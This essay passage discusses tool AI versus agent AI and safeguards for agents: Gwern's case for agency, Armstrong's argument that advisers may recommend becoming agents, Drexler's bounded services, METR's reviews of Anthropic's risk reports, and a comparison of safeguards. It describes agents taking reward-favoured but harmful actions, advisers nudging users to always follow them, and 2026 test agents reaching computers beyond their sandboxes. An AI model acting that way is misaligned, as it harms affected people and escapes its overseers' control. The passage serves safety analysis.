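If human checks take half the time a job needs, making everything else ten times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast, and even making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. The faster the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. Customers also usually want the result rather than advice. Gwern notes that YouTube moved from predicting the next video to choosing videos with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

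The other part of the reply is that learning to act makes a system more intelligent. Suppose an engineer wants to find the largest message a link will carry, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kilobytes. Finding the limit to within a kilobyte takes on the order of 1,000 tests if the sizes are random. An algorithm that chooses each size can halve the remaining range with every test, so it needs only 10. In general, choosing examples can cut the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). Gwern also points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional strength by imitating human games and superhuman strength by playing against itself.

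Experiments with language models support part of this argument. *ReTool*'s model became much better at competition mathematics by practising with a code interpreter, but the interpreter ran in a sandbox. Gwern's examples of useful action include choosing which part of an image to examine and which example to learn from, and neither choice affects anyone outside the computer. These examples show that a system benefits from making choices, but not that it needs unrestricted commands on real systems. Moreover, most of a language model's knowledge comes from predicting fixed text.

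The economic prediction has been more accurate. By 2026, leading developers were building huge numbers of practice environments for agents, and agents were completing a large share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Yudkowsky and Soares give the simplest explanation, that users want agents and investors are excited about them.

### Does an agent include an adviser?

Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match an adviser. An agent can do everything an adviser can, because it can limit itself to communicating. If A is the set of things an adviser can do and B is the set of additional actions open to an agent, then

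highest reward available from A and B together ≥ highest reward available from A alone

This is true of the best possible policies. But training has to find such a policy, and Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the losses from exploring. If one of ten commands is right, a policy choosing at random finds it once in ten tries on average. If the designers add 990 useless commands, it succeeds once in 1,000 tries. In Li and colleagues' sorting experiments, a controller with a more restricted view of the list did much better than one that received every pair of items.

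The formula also compares only rewards, so it misses any harm the reward ignores. Suppose an adviser's best plan has a measured value of 10 and does no harm, while an extra action available to the agent has a measured value of 12 but does 5 units of unmeasured harm. The agent takes the extra action because its reward is higher, although its real value is only 7. The agent would prefer the adviser's plan only if the reward counted more than 2 units of the harm.

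An agent that could limit itself to giving advice also differs from a system that can only give advice. Karnofsky wanted the inability to act as a safety feature, and a larger action set removes it. Gwern's proof is therefore a good argument about the highest score an agent could reach, but it doesn't show that an agent is as safe as an adviser.

### Advisers that recommend agents

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argues that an adviser might reintroduce the problem by itself. A user might ask it for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. Those resources include the adviser, which may be better at many tasks than anyone else available. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the adviser into an agent with that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. Getting people to consult the adviser often and always follow its advice could have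 much the same effect.

One commenter on the post answered that an instruction can include a stopping point, so a system told to make a million paperclips "and stop" wouldn't create an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits only the suggesting, and the plan can still describe an agent. The commenter countered that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

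Both are right about different systems. Google Maps can return only routes, so it cannot recommend a new agent, whereas an adviser that can write any text can recommend anything, including a program for someone to run. The range of possible outputs matters for an adviser just as the range of commands does for an agent. Armstrong acknowledged that his argument works in a toy example and that it was harder to say how far it extends to real systems.

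Whether a language model would recommend becoming an agent is now largely irrelevant, because people have already connected model output to orchestrators that run commands. Karnofsky observed that programmers can separate calculation from execution, but they can also add execution back with little effort. Some people had argued to Karnofsky that developers would probably build agents in a race for power. He replied that, even if this was true, the proper response was security measures to stop developers from launching unsafe agents.

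### Bounded services

Drexler's alternative allows systems to act but limits each one. The online forum LessWrong defines an AI service in his sense as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, such as translation, using bounded resources in bounded time. A large collection of services could eventually do everything people want from AI, including developing new services, without any single agent in charge. Drexler argues that general-purpose agents would then offer "no compelling value".

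This proposal answers Gwern's argument better than a ban on acting does, because services can still use reinforcement learning and carry out their tasks quickly. Several systems can compete on a task and check each other's work, and people can guide and monitor development without approving every step. The networks that operate compilers and solvers are already services of this kind, and they have produced savings.

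Whether services will be enough is less clear. A person who wants an AI to run a business would find one agent more convenient than a hundred services that somebody has to coordinate. Drexler himself warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, give more power to people with bad intentions, or start to behave like an agent when combined. He says the last problem needs further study.

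The limits also have to hold in practice. The agents in the 2026 tests had a bounded task and usually a budget of tokens or time, so they resembled services in design. They became dangerous because their sandboxes failed to limit which computers they could reach.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

If powerful agents are going to exist, someone has to judge how dangerous they are, and Karnofsky later helped do this. He co-authored *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

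Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the new assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

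The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of later evidence, including its own tests.

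In November, METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low. It also concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

The October review is the most important of these for the five-step argument. It gives a good reason to doubt that July's models could have caused a catastrophe, but that reason will weaken as models improve. If limited ability keeps the risk low, a company needs better safeguards before it trains a much more capable model.

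### What each safeguard can do

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow action set | Abilities that testers missed, and gains from extra access | Harm from permitted actions |
| Least access | Gains from extra access, and the size of any damage | Mistakes in setting permissions |
| Human approval of irreversible steps | Damage done before anyone intervenes | Careless approval |
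| Logging | Actions that nobody saw at the time | Delay, and more records than people can read |
| Independent testing | Unknown abilities and habits | Differences between tests and real use |

None of the five changes what training reinforces. Only a better reward or other training can do that, though independent tests can reveal flaws in the reward.

A narrow action set protects best when the permitted actions are themselves safe. MLGO's network can make a bad inlining decision, but none of its actions can produce an incorrect program. Aurora's action set was also narrow, yet its sending rate could crowd out other people's traffic. Designers therefore have to consider what the worst permitted action would do, as well as how many actions there are. Where a tool returns a certificate, they can also check the answer without trusting the policy, but most open-ended work has no certificate.

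**Least access** suits agents that need an open action set. The agent receives only the permissions its task requires. An agent that repairs a bug, for example, can change a copy of the program but can't read the customer database or publish the result. The surrounding software blocks extra access even if it would be useful to the agent. Least access depends on careful administration. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the August report, lists a case of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

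Human approval works best when it is rare. If an agent takes 1,900 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, checking them all would take almost 16 hours. If only 19 are irreversible, checking those takes less than ten minutes, and the person can spend longer on each. Software outside the agent has to determine which steps need approval, since an agent that misjudges a situation may also misjudge which of its steps are safe.

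Gwern warns that people who approve an agent's decisions can become "rubberstamps", as the overseers of military drones have. In chess, people who played with computer assistance once improved on the computer's choices, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes. Human approval may therefore make routine decisions worse. Publishing a customer's data still requires human permission, because the customer or the company has the right to refuse even when the agent's technical judgement is better.

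Logging makes investigation possible, and automatic alerts can shorten the delay before someone responds. But logging covers only the systems that keep logs, and an alert that arrives after an irreversible step cannot prevent it. Logging therefore works best with human approval, which can hold up such a step before it happens.

**Independent testing** has begun but has no agreed standards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment it ran in those months of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't yet verify much, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but readers can't easily tell whether training improved a model's behaviour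 or only its performance on the tests.

Several imperfect safeguards can be much stronger together if they fail independently. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of harmful actions, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a single fault disables all three 1% of the time, about 11 in 1,000 get through, nearly all because of that fault. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, one wrong setting opened the sandbox to the internet and also made the prompt inaccurate, because it stated that there was no internet access.
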